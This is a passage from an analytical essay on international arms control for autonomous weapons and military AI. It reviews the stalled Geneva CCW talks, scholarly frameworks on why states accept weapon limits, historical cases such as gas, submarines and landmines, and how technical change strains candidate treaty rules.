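For those who blame the consensus rule, the obvious remedy is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. After the talks failed in 2021, World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’ Has Just Been Cleared* found it surprising only that campaigners had stayed so long. Opponents of landmines left the CCW after one disappointing review conference in 1996, and opponents of cluster munitions left after one attempt in 2006. Each group had a treaty text within two years. The campaign against autonomous weapons stayed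 through two conference cycles, partly because the pandemic disrupted its work.

It then stayed for a third, though its supporters also worked to build support elsewhere. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference in February 2023 at which more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding instrument, and Austria held a larger meeting in Vienna in April 2024. Similar conferences had helped the landmine treaty gain support. The natural time to move would have been after a vote on the final text in November 2026, but no vote took place and the only result was another mandate. Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would now have to act elsewhere.

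Rosert and Sauer recommended staying in the CCW and replacing consensus with majority voting. This would keep the major powers in the talks while removing their veto. But the mandates, including those of 2021 and 2026, require consensus, and the states that benefit from this rule would have to agree to remove it. Nothing in the November conference suggests that they would. If the majority insisted on a vote anyway, the opponents could walk out, and the result would differ little from a treaty made in another forum.

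The main objection to leaving the Geneva talks is that a treaty without the major producers restrains little. The United States, Russia, China and India have stayed out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them.

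Supporters answer that such treaties also affect states outside them. Rosert and Sauer cite research that ranks the mine ban among the most effective arms control agreements, because the stigma it attached to mines led even some non-parties to comply. A treaty can also close markets, since members promise not to buy or transfer the weapon. That would matter to states that export loitering munitions, such as Turkey and Israel.

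It is doubtful that this would work well for autonomous weapons. Stigma depends on people being able to see who has broken the rule. A mine remains in the ground as evidence, but a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target. The manufacturer can say that a person did. Closing markets would also do little about weapons that Russia, China and the United States build for their own forces.

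How much the objection matters depends on what one wants from a treaty. For the ICRC or Human Rights Watch, a rule that protects civilians from the armies and police forces of a hundred countries is worth having, even if the largest militaries refuse it. Aguirre wanted a treaty to show that rival military powers can limit a dangerous technology together. A treaty made without those powers would give campaigners and smaller states more practice, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the United States, Russia and China could restrain one another.

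## Why states accept limits on some weapons and not others

The United States, Russia and China have joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons and the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, but not the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. In 2015 the lawyers Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof separately asked why states accept some limits and not others, and in 2022 Scharre and Lamberth simplified their answers. These writers all emphasised a weapon's military usefulness. Matthijs Maas, then a doctoral researcher in law, stressed social causes: shared norms, networks of experts and the way complex organisations fail.

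### The criteria of Watts and Crootof

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reviewed the law on thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear bombs. He thought that six traits helped to explain why states had regulated some and not others:

- Effectiveness: States rarely give up a weapon that can win a war or reach an enemy they could not otherwise reach. Incendiary weapons have survived repeated campaigns against them partly because they can reach soldiers inside fortifications.
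- Novelty: The record is mixed. States accepted early limits on gas and on bombing from balloons, but they resisted limits on submarines and nuclear weapons.
- Deployment: States are readier to ban a weapon that few armies have fielded. Once it is widespread, they may accept rules on its use but usually not a ban.
- Medical compatibility: Weapons tend to escape regulation if field hospitals can treat the wounds they cause. States readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect, because surgeons struggle to find them.
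- Disruptiveness: Powerful states try to ban weapons that threaten their position, and they nearly always fail.
- Notoriety: Public disgust makes limits more likely, and a patient campaign can create it.

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) asked more narrowly which bans states had both adopted and obeyed. She drew eight factors from cases ranging from the crossbow to cluster munitions, then applied them to the autonomous weapons of the time.

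| Factor | Effect on a ban | Autonomous weapons in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary suffering | Little by itself, because states disagree about which weapons cause it | Neutral: a robot's bullet wounds like a soldier's |
| Indiscriminate effects | Little by itself, as nuclear weapons show | Neutral: forces can direct them at lawful targets |
| Ineffectiveness | Helps | Against: they can react faster than people |
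| Other means to the same end | Helps | Against: many of their tasks have no substitute |
| A clear and narrow text | Helps | Against: their uses are still emerging and violations are hard to see |
| Earlier regulation | Helps, unless new technology makes the weapon more useful | Neutral: none is directly relevant |
| Public concern and campaigning | Helps, but is not decisive | In favour: the campaign is strong |
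| Commitment by enough states, including producers | Essential | Against: few states want a ban |

Crootof found that only one factor favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She concluded that states were unlikely to agree on a ban unless they defined the weapons so narrowly that it covered almost nothing, and she recommended regulating their use instead.

She thought that terrible injuries mattered mainly because they aroused public concern. Campaigners have claimed that nearly every weapon they wanted to ban causes unnecessary suffering or strikes indiscriminately, so the argument does little to distinguish successful campaigns from failed ones. Scharre and Lamberth later summarised her as making a stronger claim, that states are more likely to ban weapons with these effects.

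### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth grouped the factors under two headings. The first, desirability, is the balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness. A government would like to keep the weapon and deny it to its enemies, but it can usually restrain them only by accepting limits too. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes painful wounds, kills civilians indiscriminately, tempts states to strike first in a crisis or threatens the people in power.

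Feasibility is whether restraint would last if states wanted it. It depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can comply with it, whether states can verify each other's compliance, and how many states must take part. Scharre and Lamberth thought arms control had the best chance when desirability and feasibility were both high.

The scheme draws on historical cases, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. A limit counted as successful if it restrained what states did, even imperfectly or temporarily. Its legal status made little difference to whether it succeeded. In World War I, states broke a binding treaty on gas, but they have complied with informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which since 1985 has restricted exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons.

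Nuclear weapons show how much military value matters. They cause far more suffering than gas, yet the states that have them keep them because no other weapon gives the same advantage. The number of states that must agree also helps to explain why some limits hold and others fail. In 1097 and 1139 popes banned the crossbow, which let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight. Medieval rulers may have disliked it too, but they faced armed rivals and soon hired crossbowmen. Japan's rulers had more success limiting firearms, which were as useful as the crossbow, partly because only one government had to agree. After unifying the country in 1603, the Tokugawa government moved gunsmiths to one city, put them on salary and ordered very few guns. Japan largely did without firearms for some 250 years.

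When a limit involves several states, they comply mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version of Lamberth and Scharre's study, cites the political scientist James Morrow, who examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did the same.

### Blinding lasers, submarines and gas

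Blinding lasers fit the scheme well. Many people considered permanent blindness an unusually cruel injury, although Scharre and Lamberth found it hard to explain why it would be worse than death, which the law permits. Armies gave up little, because the 1995 protocol still allows "dazzlers", lasers that blind people temporarily. American troops in Iraq used them in 2006 against drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. The rule is also clear, and it has held so far without inspections. Crootof thought the ban set little precedent for autonomous weapons, because armies could achieve much the same end without blinding lasers.

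Submarine warfare shows how a rule can fail even when governments try to keep it. Under the rule, a merchant crew had to reach safety before a warship sank their vessel. This hardly suited submarines, which had no room for another crew and which even a lightly armed ship could destroy on the surface. German submarines mostly followed the rule in the first months of World War I. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and told their captains to fire on any submarine clearly pursuing them with hostile intent. In February 1915 Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused. After two years of attacks and pauses, Germany lifted all restrictions in January 1917.

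Submarine warfare in World War II began in much the same way. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey the rule, which governments had reaffirmed in the 1930s. Germany loosened the order within weeks because merchant ships again carried guns and could now radio a submarine's position to British warships. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

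Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure of the submarine rule to its design, because submarines could not follow it without losing their main advantage. They suggest that a complete ban, or an agreement to attack only warships, might have worked better. Watts argues that the rule failed because submarines let navies reach targets they otherwise could not, and states consistently rejected limits on weapons of that kind. If he is right, a complete ban would probably have failed too.

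Poison gas is harder to interpret. Germany had twice fired gas shells without effect before releasing 170 tons of chlorine at Ypres in April 1915. Other armies followed, and by the end of the war they had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, because it caused few deaths among soldiers with protective equipment. States banned its use in 1925, though many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In World War II the major powers held large stocks but hardly used them in battle, even as they bombed one another's cities.

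Scharre and Lamberth attribute the change to what armies had learned. In 1915 generals hoped gas would break the stalemate. By 1939 they knew it would not, and that the enemy would retaliate with gas. Restraint was weaker where the victims could not retaliate. Japan used gas in China, and the Syrian government later used it against its own people. Gas does have some military value, because the threat of it makes soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their vision and breathing and worsen their aim. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that for most states the suffering gas causes and the fear of retaliation outweigh this advantage.

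### Prediction or hindsight

The factors in these studies come from the same cases they are supposed to explain, and none of the studies gives them numerical weights. Watts acknowledged that politics, religion, timing and personalities may matter more than a weapon's traits, and that one weapon can have some traits that favor limits and others that work against them. Crootof's last factor, the commitment of states, is nearly circular because it explains bans by states' willingness to adopt them.

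The ratings also depend on who makes them. Watts thought gas had never offered much military advantage, and so counted its ban as evidence that states give up ineffective weapons. Crootof thought gas had been useful in many situations, and so treated the ban as an exception to that rule. Scharre and Lamberth regarded the 1899 ban on expanding bullets as largely successful, but Lena Trabucco, who studies military law at the University of Copenhagen, cites it to show how fragile humanitarian law is when enforcement is weak. Watts used blinding lasers as an example both of a new weapon that states were slow to regulate and of an undeployed weapon that they were willing to give up. Someone who already knows whether states limited a weapon can easily find a trait that explains the outcome. A fair test would have people rate weapons before they knew which ones states went on to limit.

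Crootof expected no successful ban on autonomous weapons, and Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, thought it unlikely that states would soon agree to a ban or to any specific regulation that many of them would ratify. By November 2026, there was still no ban or widely ratified regulation. This is weak support for their theories, because most proposals for arms control fail, so a person with no theory could have made the same forecast, and because the two lawyers reached it for conflicting reasons. Crootof expected states to refuse because the weapons had proved uniquely effective, while Watts expected it mainly because nobody yet knew how effective they were.

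Scharre and Lamberth made a more impressive forecast about landmines. In October 2022 they wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine might lead other countries to wonder whether giving up mines had been worth the military disadvantage. In 2025 five countries near Russia gave notice that they would leave the mine ban treaty. Mines were as cruel as before, but they had become more valuable to those countries. The forecast was not especially bold, since Finland had already raised the possibility of leaving in 2014. Even so, the scheme correctly indicated which way states would move when a weapon's value changed. It is much less useful for predicting how valuable a weapon must become before a ban fails.

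### Applying the scheme to military AI

Scharre and Lamberth did not grade weapons on a scale. The table below summarises what they wrote about AI, except for entries marked with an asterisk, which are not theirs. The reasons for those entries follow the table.

| Factor | All military AI | Autonomous weapons aimed at people | Autonomous weapons aimed at vehicles and ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | High, or believed to be | Medium and rising* | High* |
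| Perceived horribleness | Low for most uses* | High* | Low* |
| Clarity of a limit | Low | Medium* | Low* |
| Ability to comply | Low* | Medium* | Low* |
| Ability to verify | Low | Low, but higher if states ban all small armed drones | Low |
| States needed | Many | Many* | Fewer for advanced missiles, many for drones* |

A ban on all military AI does poorly on almost every factor that leads states to accept limits on a weapon. Most military AI does not provoke horror, and "no AI" is a far less clear rule than "no gas". Armies would also find it almost impossible to buy civilian software and services that contain no AI.

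A ban on autonomous weapons that target people looks more promising. Armies have many other ways to kill enemy soldiers, which limits what they would lose, although autonomy becomes more valuable where jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Many people also find machines hunting humans repellent, even if the wounds are no different from those caused by other weapons. "No machine may attack people" is a short rule, but it is hard to apply because vehicles carry people and a sensor may mistake a person for something else. Small drones are also cheap enough for many states to acquire, so many states would have to take part.

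Autonomous weapons aimed at vehicles and ships are harder to limit. Missile defences have to react faster than a crew can, and no other weapon does the same job. Weapons of this kind also arouse less public disgust, because they mostly threaten military equipment and the people who operate it. Any acceptable limit would exempt missile defences, so it would allow some uses and prohibit others, as the submarine rules did. Britain called the guns on its merchant ships defensive, and a state could say the same of an autonomous missile battery near a border. The low rating for horribleness is the most doubtful, because Scharre and Lamberth count a risk to stability as a form of horribleness. A government that expected opposing machines to start a war by accident, as Aguirre did, would rate these weapons as more horrible than drones that hunt people.

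The table therefore matches the view of the ICRC and Aguirre that weapons aimed at people are the best candidates for a ban. Yet the Geneva draft of July 2026 contained no such ban. The scheme can explain the omission by the number of states needed and the difficulty of verification, but it could also have explained a ban by public revulsion and the alternatives available to armies.

Limits on military AI are hard to verify because rivals cannot see each other's software. Inspectors could examine it, but a state might change it after they left, and the inspection itself could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. States could instead limit what is visible, such as a weapon's size or payload, as Cold War treaties did when they banned whole classes of missile and not just those with nuclear warheads. They could also set rules for how machines behave, but a software update could change that behaviour,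 and some uses, such as advising nuclear commanders, are hidden. Chips are easier to track than algorithms as long as only a few firms can make the best ones. In 2020 the United States used this bottleneck to cut off China's Huawei from advanced chips, but such controls also encourage a rival to build its own factories. States also have little experience of verification outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones on other weapons since World War II: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that states have since abandoned.

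### Norms and expert communities

When states cannot inspect each other, they may need other ways to limit weapons. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) looked for alternatives in the history of nuclear weapons. He argued that institutionalised norms can slow a weapon's spread and that organised communities of experts can bring about arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) places him among the writers who turn to norms, openness and expert communities when formal verification proves unworkable.

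A norm is a shared expectation about how a responsible state behaves. It becomes institutionalised when treaties, agencies and official routines sustain it, so its supporters do not have to keep winning the argument for it. A government considering a forbidden weapon then has to overcome officials whose job is to uphold the treaty and domestic opponents who can call the plan illegal. It may also feel less need for the weapon because its neighbours have renounced it too.

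Nuclear history gives some support to the view that norms can limit the spread of weapons. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades. There are nine, and only North Korea has left the treaty. But norms were not the only restraint. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium that is hard to produce, and many American allies could rely on the United States to protect them. AI software is much easier to copy than enriched uranium is to produce, so limits on military AI would depend more on norms. A norm might still succeed if it covered only a particular use of AI, just as the norm against poison gas does not prohibit the chemical industry.

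It is less clear how such a norm would begin. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) traces the International Atomic Energy Agency to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and much of the taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of World War I. If norms usually form only after a disaster, they will not prevent the first one. The protocol on blinding lasers did not follow a disaster, but its supporters could point to blindness, an injury that everyone could picture.

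Maas's other social cause is the epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and its remedy. Peter Haas, the political scientist who popularised the term in 1992, said that members also share values, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt. These experts have the most influence when officials do not understand a technical problem they face. The officials ask for advice, some of the experts take government posts, and colleagues in rival countries give their own governments similar advice. Negotiators on both sides then start with the same understanding of the problem.

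Emanuel Adler described this process in a 1992 study of nuclear arms control, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites. American strategists and scientists developed the idea that both superpowers would be safer if neither could gain by striking first. They brought this idea into government and discussed it with Soviet scientists, and it became part of the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

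AI researchers have some of the advantages of an epistemic community. Governments need their knowledge, and many researchers know colleagues in rival countries. Their open letters showed that thousands could agree on a danger. But an epistemic community also needs an agreed remedy, and AI researchers do not have one, so officials could get different advice from different experts. The 2015 letter asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* proposes separate rules for weapons that use modern AI, and would define those weapons by their behavior. Scharre and Lamberth suggested limits on a weapon's physical features or on chips, while Bogosian wanted better engineering instead of a ban.

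Many of the experts also work for companies that sell AI to armed forces or hope to. For example, the American arms company Anduril has announced a partnership with OpenAI. Google's employees showed in 2018 that staff can oppose their employer, but a researcher who advises a government on limits may be advising it to restrict the employer's products. Nuclear experts had conflicts of interest too, since many worked for weapons laboratories or the military, but their main employer was usually the government that would sign the treaty. AI companies have their own interests and can lobby against an agreement their government wants.

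Disagreement among AI experts is a weaker objection. American nuclear scientists disagreed bitterly about the hydrogen bomb and missile defence, but arms control still advanced because one group had a coherent plan and access to officials. A smaller group of AI researchers might likewise advance arms control without a consensus if it developed a specific proposal and had counterparts in China. *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that small, like-minded groups may have to settle norms first, which takes time and can fragment international rules.

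Researchers also have to learn arms diplomacy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that over eight years he had "slowly learned to navigate this world." He is among the best-known researchers in the field, and few of his colleagues have spent as long on the subject.

### Normal accidents

Maas also argued that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", which makes promises of meaningful human control largely inadequate. The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term in 1984, after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in a system whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and whose steps follow one another too quickly for people to stop a failure from spreading. Adding safeguards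 does not always help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

Military AI can be both unpredictable and fast. A trained model may respond to an unfamiliar situation in a way its makers did not expect, and rival armies cannot test their systems against each other before a war. Armies often use these systems because they are fast. A human supervisor sees only part of what is happening, usually through the same sensors and displays that may be causing the problem.

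In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Crootof says the ship's Aegis air-defence system may have played a part. The system's data showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Because people made the decision to fire, a rule that only a person may order an attack would not have prevented the disaster.

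Maas's argument counts against a treaty that requires human control but leaves everything else about a weapon's safety to the state that fields it. It doesn't show that human control is useless, or that AI will cause more accidents than people do. The theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, and a weapon that fails once a century is very different from one that fails every month. Designers can also slow a system down or restrict where it operates, which gives people more time to catch an error, and human soldiers make terrible mistakes too.

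Accidents can also destroy an agreement. Early in World War II, Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing populated areas. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. If military AI is as prone to accidents as Maas thought, machines will sometimes break rules that their governments mean to keep. The victim may be unable to tell a malfunction from an order, and Morrow's findings suggest that it will probably respond in kind. This makes the norms Maas hoped for harder to achieve, because they would have to survive unintended violations.

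### Whether norms can change what states will give up

M. W. Royse, whom Crootof quotes, wrote in 1928 that states restrict a weapon roughly in inverse proportion to its effectiveness. Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth accept a milder version, in which norms may determine what happens to weapons of modest value, but states keep the weapons they think they need. Maas gives norms and experts a larger role, because they can influence what a government thinks it needs.

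The two sides agree on some points. Scharre and Lamberth recognise that old prohibitions on poison made the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons easier to achieve. Crootof observes that a ban can change how people see a weapon. Military manuals now tend to say that biological weapons are forbidden because they are indiscriminate, without relying on the treaty that bans them. The United States had not joined the mine ban treaty and had long argued that mines were militarily useful, but in 2014 it said it would stop producing and acquiring the mines the treaty covers. The two sides disagree about how far such changes can go when a weapon is valuable.

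The case of gas doesn't show whether states limit a weapon because people hate it or because it is ineffective, since after 1918 people both hated gas and knew that it would not win a war. The bombing of cities is a better test because it was hated but thought to be effective. The League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians in 1938, and Franklin Roosevelt appealed to the warring governments to avoid it when war began the next year. By 1945 air forces had levelled whole cities and killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. The norm was widely shared, but no institution supported it and it had no workable rule for military targets inside cities, so Maas could fairly answer that this was not the kind of norm he meant.

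The mine ban did have institutions, and it lasted longer. More than 160 states joined, and most stayed when Russia's neighbours decided to leave. Its institutions had persuaded many states to give up a useful weapon, but could not stop those that expected to need it soon from leaving. The use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine now gives the public more reason to fear them and armies more reason to buy them.

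## Whether arms control can keep pace with innovation

Many scholars doubted that a treaty could keep up with military AI, which changes from year to year. They called this the pacing problem, meaning that technology tends to change faster than the law made to govern it. By contrast, Russia's neighbours gave notice that they would leave the mine ban treaty because their security had changed, while landmines were much the same as in 1997.

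### The sceptical argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Military AI changes faster than states can negotiate or amend a treaty.
2. A rule for a technology that is still developing therefore has to rest on a forecast of what the technology will become.
3. Such forecasts usually fail.

If all three are true, a treaty will either arrive after armies have fielded the weapons or prohibit something that nobody builds.

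Changing when governments regulate a technology does not obviously help, because of a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early on, governments can still steer the technology but know too little about it to write good rules. By the time they know enough, armies and companies have come to depend on it.

Scharre and Lamberth found from the history of weapons that an early ban is easier in one respect, because no armed service relies on the weapon yet and no officials have a stake in defending it. But nobody knows how useful the weapon will be, so states hesitate to give up something that might win a war. They also may not know how terrible it will be, as governments grasped the full horror of gas and nuclear weapons only after armies had used them. With AI, exaggerated expectations add to the difficulty. Armies that think of AI as a "game-changing"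 technology don't want to put any use of it off limits, and a belief in its superhuman precision makes dangerous uses look safe. Scharre and Lamberth expected these beliefs to become more realistic with experience, but by then armies may have built the systems into their forces.

Early bans are also rare. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) treats the protocol on blinding lasers as an exception because states adopted it before anyone had fielded the weapon. Small drones followed the more usual course. The Islamic State bought them commercially and modified them to drop munitions in Iraq and Syria before governments had done much about it. The Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020) compares AI with earlier technologies that armies exploited first and governments tried to control only after a public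 outcry.

A late rule can still be a good one, however. States banned the use of gas ten years after Ypres, and landmines after generations of use. By then they knew what the weapons did and what they would lose by giving them up, but the weapons had done harm in the meantime. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for weapons whose first use could be disastrous, because states may not get a chance to learn from it.

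### Anderson and Waxman's case against a treaty

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman based much of their case on how gradually automation arrives. They imagined a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first it looks for signs of enemy weapons and a soldier decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot starts the attack and the soldier can only veto it. A later version fires by itself and asks permission only if it expects more than a certain amount of civilian harm. Designers also have a reason to do without the radio link, since an enemy could jam it. Each step is small and makes military sense, and none clearly marks the point at which the robot becomes autonomous. Anderson and Waxman concluded that states would be unable to agree on which weapons a ban covered.

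They also thought that the states most likely to build the weapons would be the least likely to accept a ban, and that cheating would be hard to prevent because civilian industry uses the same technology. A ban on development, they argued, would also prevent anyone from finding out whether automation could spare civilians. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a post for the website Lawfare, Anderson made similar objections to the temporary halt that the UN's special rapporteur had proposed.

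Anderson and Waxman thought a treaty that regulated the weapons without banning them was premature, because specific rules would soon be obsolete and rules general enough to last might have no content.

But Anderson and Waxman argued that lawyers should take part in weapons design from the start, because engineers' early choices are hard to reverse. They wanted the United States to develop its own standards for reviewing autonomous weapons, overcome its habit of secrecy enough to explain them, and discuss them with other states until shared expectations formed. They suggested that the first autonomous weapons could follow blunt rules, such as holding fire whenever the sensors detect a person within a set distance of the target. They warned that an unlawful autonomous weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one, and hoped that under common norms, selling or using the unlawful kind would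 harm a state's diplomatic standing.

The Geneva group agreed on a definition in 2026, which counts against Anderson and Waxman's prediction that states could not agree on what to cover. Lawmakers can also draw a line when technology changes gradually. In 1868 the St Petersburg Declaration banned explosive bullets and shells weighing less than 400 grams. That limit was arbitrary, but an arbitrary limit can work if each side can tell whether it covers a weapon, and anyone can weigh a shell. Successive versions of Anderson and Waxman's robot might look identical from the outside, so their example is better evidence that a rule would be hard to verify than that states could not define one.

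Anderson and Waxman's own proposal has had mixed results. They hoped national standards would spread, and evidently such standards can. The Pentagon's 2012 directive was one government's internal rule, but Persi Paoli and colleagues credited it with influencing the terms of the Geneva talks and some states' positions, and the 2026 definition stays close to its wording. However, mainly the vocabulary has spread, and a state can adopt the Pentagon's definition without giving up any weapon.

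Anderson (2017) later asked why anyone was in a hurry to regulate hypothetical weapons when cyber weapons had already been used and still had no treaty. The comparison can also support starting earlier with autonomous weapons, if the limited progress on cyber weapons is what happens when states wait until weapons are in use. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that UN members had discussed the security of information technology since 1998 without agreeing on a definition of a cyber weapon, let alone a binding treaty. The members' main achievement was a set of 11 voluntary norms in 2015.

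### Managing a race that has already begun

Edward Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, argued that a ban on autonomous weapons could not keep military competition out of AI. AI research had been connected with defence throughout its history, so in his view the race was well under way. He also pointed out that such a ban would not cover some of the riskiest military uses of AI, because they do not select and attack targets.

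Geist wanted AI researchers to develop a "security culture" of watching for military uses of their field, and to build the basis for "Track II" diplomacy, or unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. He saw this work as preparation for later agreements, so he disagreed with the campaigners more about what should come first than about whether arms control was worth having.

The nuclear test ban gives Geist's approach some support. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, governments set up a Group of Scientific Experts in 1976 to study how to detect nuclear tests, and concluded the treaty in 1996. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had no such group, and leading AI companies were noticeably absent from them in 2020. But the precedent also shows how slow expert work can be. This is a greater problem for AI because a method for inspecting one generation of systems may not work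 on the next, whereas a method for detecting underground explosions remains useful for decades. Geist's plan therefore reduces the need for an early forecast, but verification could still fall behind the technology.

### What the delegates at The Hague foresaw

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague tried to regulate weapons whose development they could only guess at. They banned expanding bullets, projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, and the dropping of projectiles from balloons. Scharre and Lamberth note that the delegates correctly identified weapons that would cause trouble, but based the rules on assumptions that proved false.

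Gas is the usual example of a loophole, because Germany could answer protests over Ypres by pointing out that the declaration did not cover canisters. Covering them would have removed that legal excuse, but it would probably not have prevented the attack. Germany had already fired 3,000 projectiles containing a chemical irritant at British troops in October 1914, and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions the following January. It switched to canisters because the shells had not worked, and in Russia the gas had liquefied in the cold. Both sides were soon firing gas shells without pretending to follow the rule.

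Wording broad enough to cover future machines is of little help if those machines change how war works, as the early rules on air attack showed. Delegates first banned dropping projectiles from balloons for only five years, because they were unsure what the new machines would do. The ban lapsed, and states renewed it in 1907. They also prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase general enough to cover the aeroplane, which had first flown four years earlier. On land, an army has to fight its way into a defended town but can simply enter an undefended one. Aircraft could fly over a town's defences and bomb it anyway, so the distinction no longer separated places that needed bombing from places that did not. A month into World War I, a German airship killed nine civilians in Liège, and Germany went on to make 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain.

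The bans on bullets had the opposite history. The 400-gram limit of 1868 is obsolete, because armies now routinely fire tracer rounds, small grenades and explosive bullets meant for equipment, all of which it technically forbids. Crootof has called such treaty provisions "jurisprudential space junk" because they remain formally in force after technology has outdated them. The rule's purpose has lasted better than its text, since armies have not commonly used bullets designed to explode inside a person's body. The ban on expanding bullets has also influenced armies for more than a century, although police forces and private citizens came to use these bullets regularly.

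These cases support the sceptics' third premise for technical details and tactics, but less so for purposes, since the delegates understood quite well which kinds of harm they wanted to prevent. Governments also did not rely on a single forecast. Scharre and Lamberth list 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which leading powers met to discuss arms control, often with little or no result.

### Three rules from 2015

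Suppose that in 2015 diplomats had wanted a rule of one sentence. They could have based it on the technique inside the weapon, on what the weapon does or on the control that people keep:

- **Technique:** No state may use a weapon that identifies its target with a trained neural network.
- **Function:** No state may use a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.
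- **Human control:** A person must exercise meaningful control over each individual attack.

Two kinds of system in wartime use by 2026 would have tested these rules. The first is the attack drone with autonomous terminal guidance, used in the war in Ukraine. A pilot flies the drone by video and marks a target, and software then steers it over the last stretch, even if jamming has cut the radio link. The second is software that recommends targets to an officer. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* includes platforms that assist with real-time targeting among the AI systems already in the field. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's language model, Claude, was in use during the Iran war through the Maven Smart System, an American military platform for intelligence and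 targeting.

Under the technique rule, the drone is illegal if its software recognises a tank with a neural network, but legal if it follows a patch of pixels from one video frame to the next, as older trackers do. Both drones hit the tank that the pilot chose, and the enemy could not tell them apart in flight. The rule does not cover software that recommends targets, because that is not a weapon. Replacing "weapon" with "military system" would cover it, but could also prohibit a program that helps soldiers find mines.

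The function rule permits the drone as long as the pilot chose the particular target. If the link fails 500 metres from the target tank and the drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour, it flies the last 18 seconds on its own. If the tank drives behind some trees and two tanks come out, the software has to choose between them, and the rule arguably prohibits what it permitted a moment earlier. A software update that let the drone search for a new target whenever it lost the first would clearly make the drone illegal. Recommending targets remains legal in all these cases because a person orders each attack.

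The human control rule applies to both systems. A pilot who saw the tank seconds before impact probably had meaningful control, but this is less clear if the drone flies alone for several minutes. An officer who has a minute to examine each recommendation and can see the evidence behind it may also have control, but one who approves a long list at a glance does not. The rule sets no minimum for time or evidence, so each government can decide for itself that it complies.

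| Rule | Drone with terminal guidance | Software that recommends targets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Prohibited only if it uses a neural network | Not covered | Other techniques can do the same job |
| Function | Permitted if a person chose the target | Not covered | Misses decisions that people make on a machine's advice |
| Human control | Usually permitted on short flights | Covered, and prohibited if approval is empty | Does not say how much control is enough |

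Innovation undermines the technique rule more than the other two. Neural networks became an ordinary way to process images, so a rule that might have looked narrow in 2015 would now affect many weapons whose targets people choose. The gap in the function rule was foreseen. In 2012 the Pentagon's directive expressly allowed weapons to point out possible targets to their operators, and in 2016 Geist warned about uses that do not select targets. The human control rule was already as vague in 2015 as it is now.

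Crootof's 2015 definition supports this reading. She complained that nobody had defined autonomy in weapons coherently in terms of the law of armed conflict, so people mixed legal, ethical and political arguments. Her definition covered weapons that can select and attack targets independently "based on conclusions derived from gathered information" and on constraints set in advance. It depends on what the weapon can do and mentions no particular technique. The chair of the Geneva group explained the 2026 definition in the same way. A definition by function therefore remained usable through eleven years of rapid progress in AI. The rules on use that Crootof preferred to a ban can allow for different places and targets, but they need to be more detailed, and innovation tends to make the details outdated.

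### How innovation disrupts a rule

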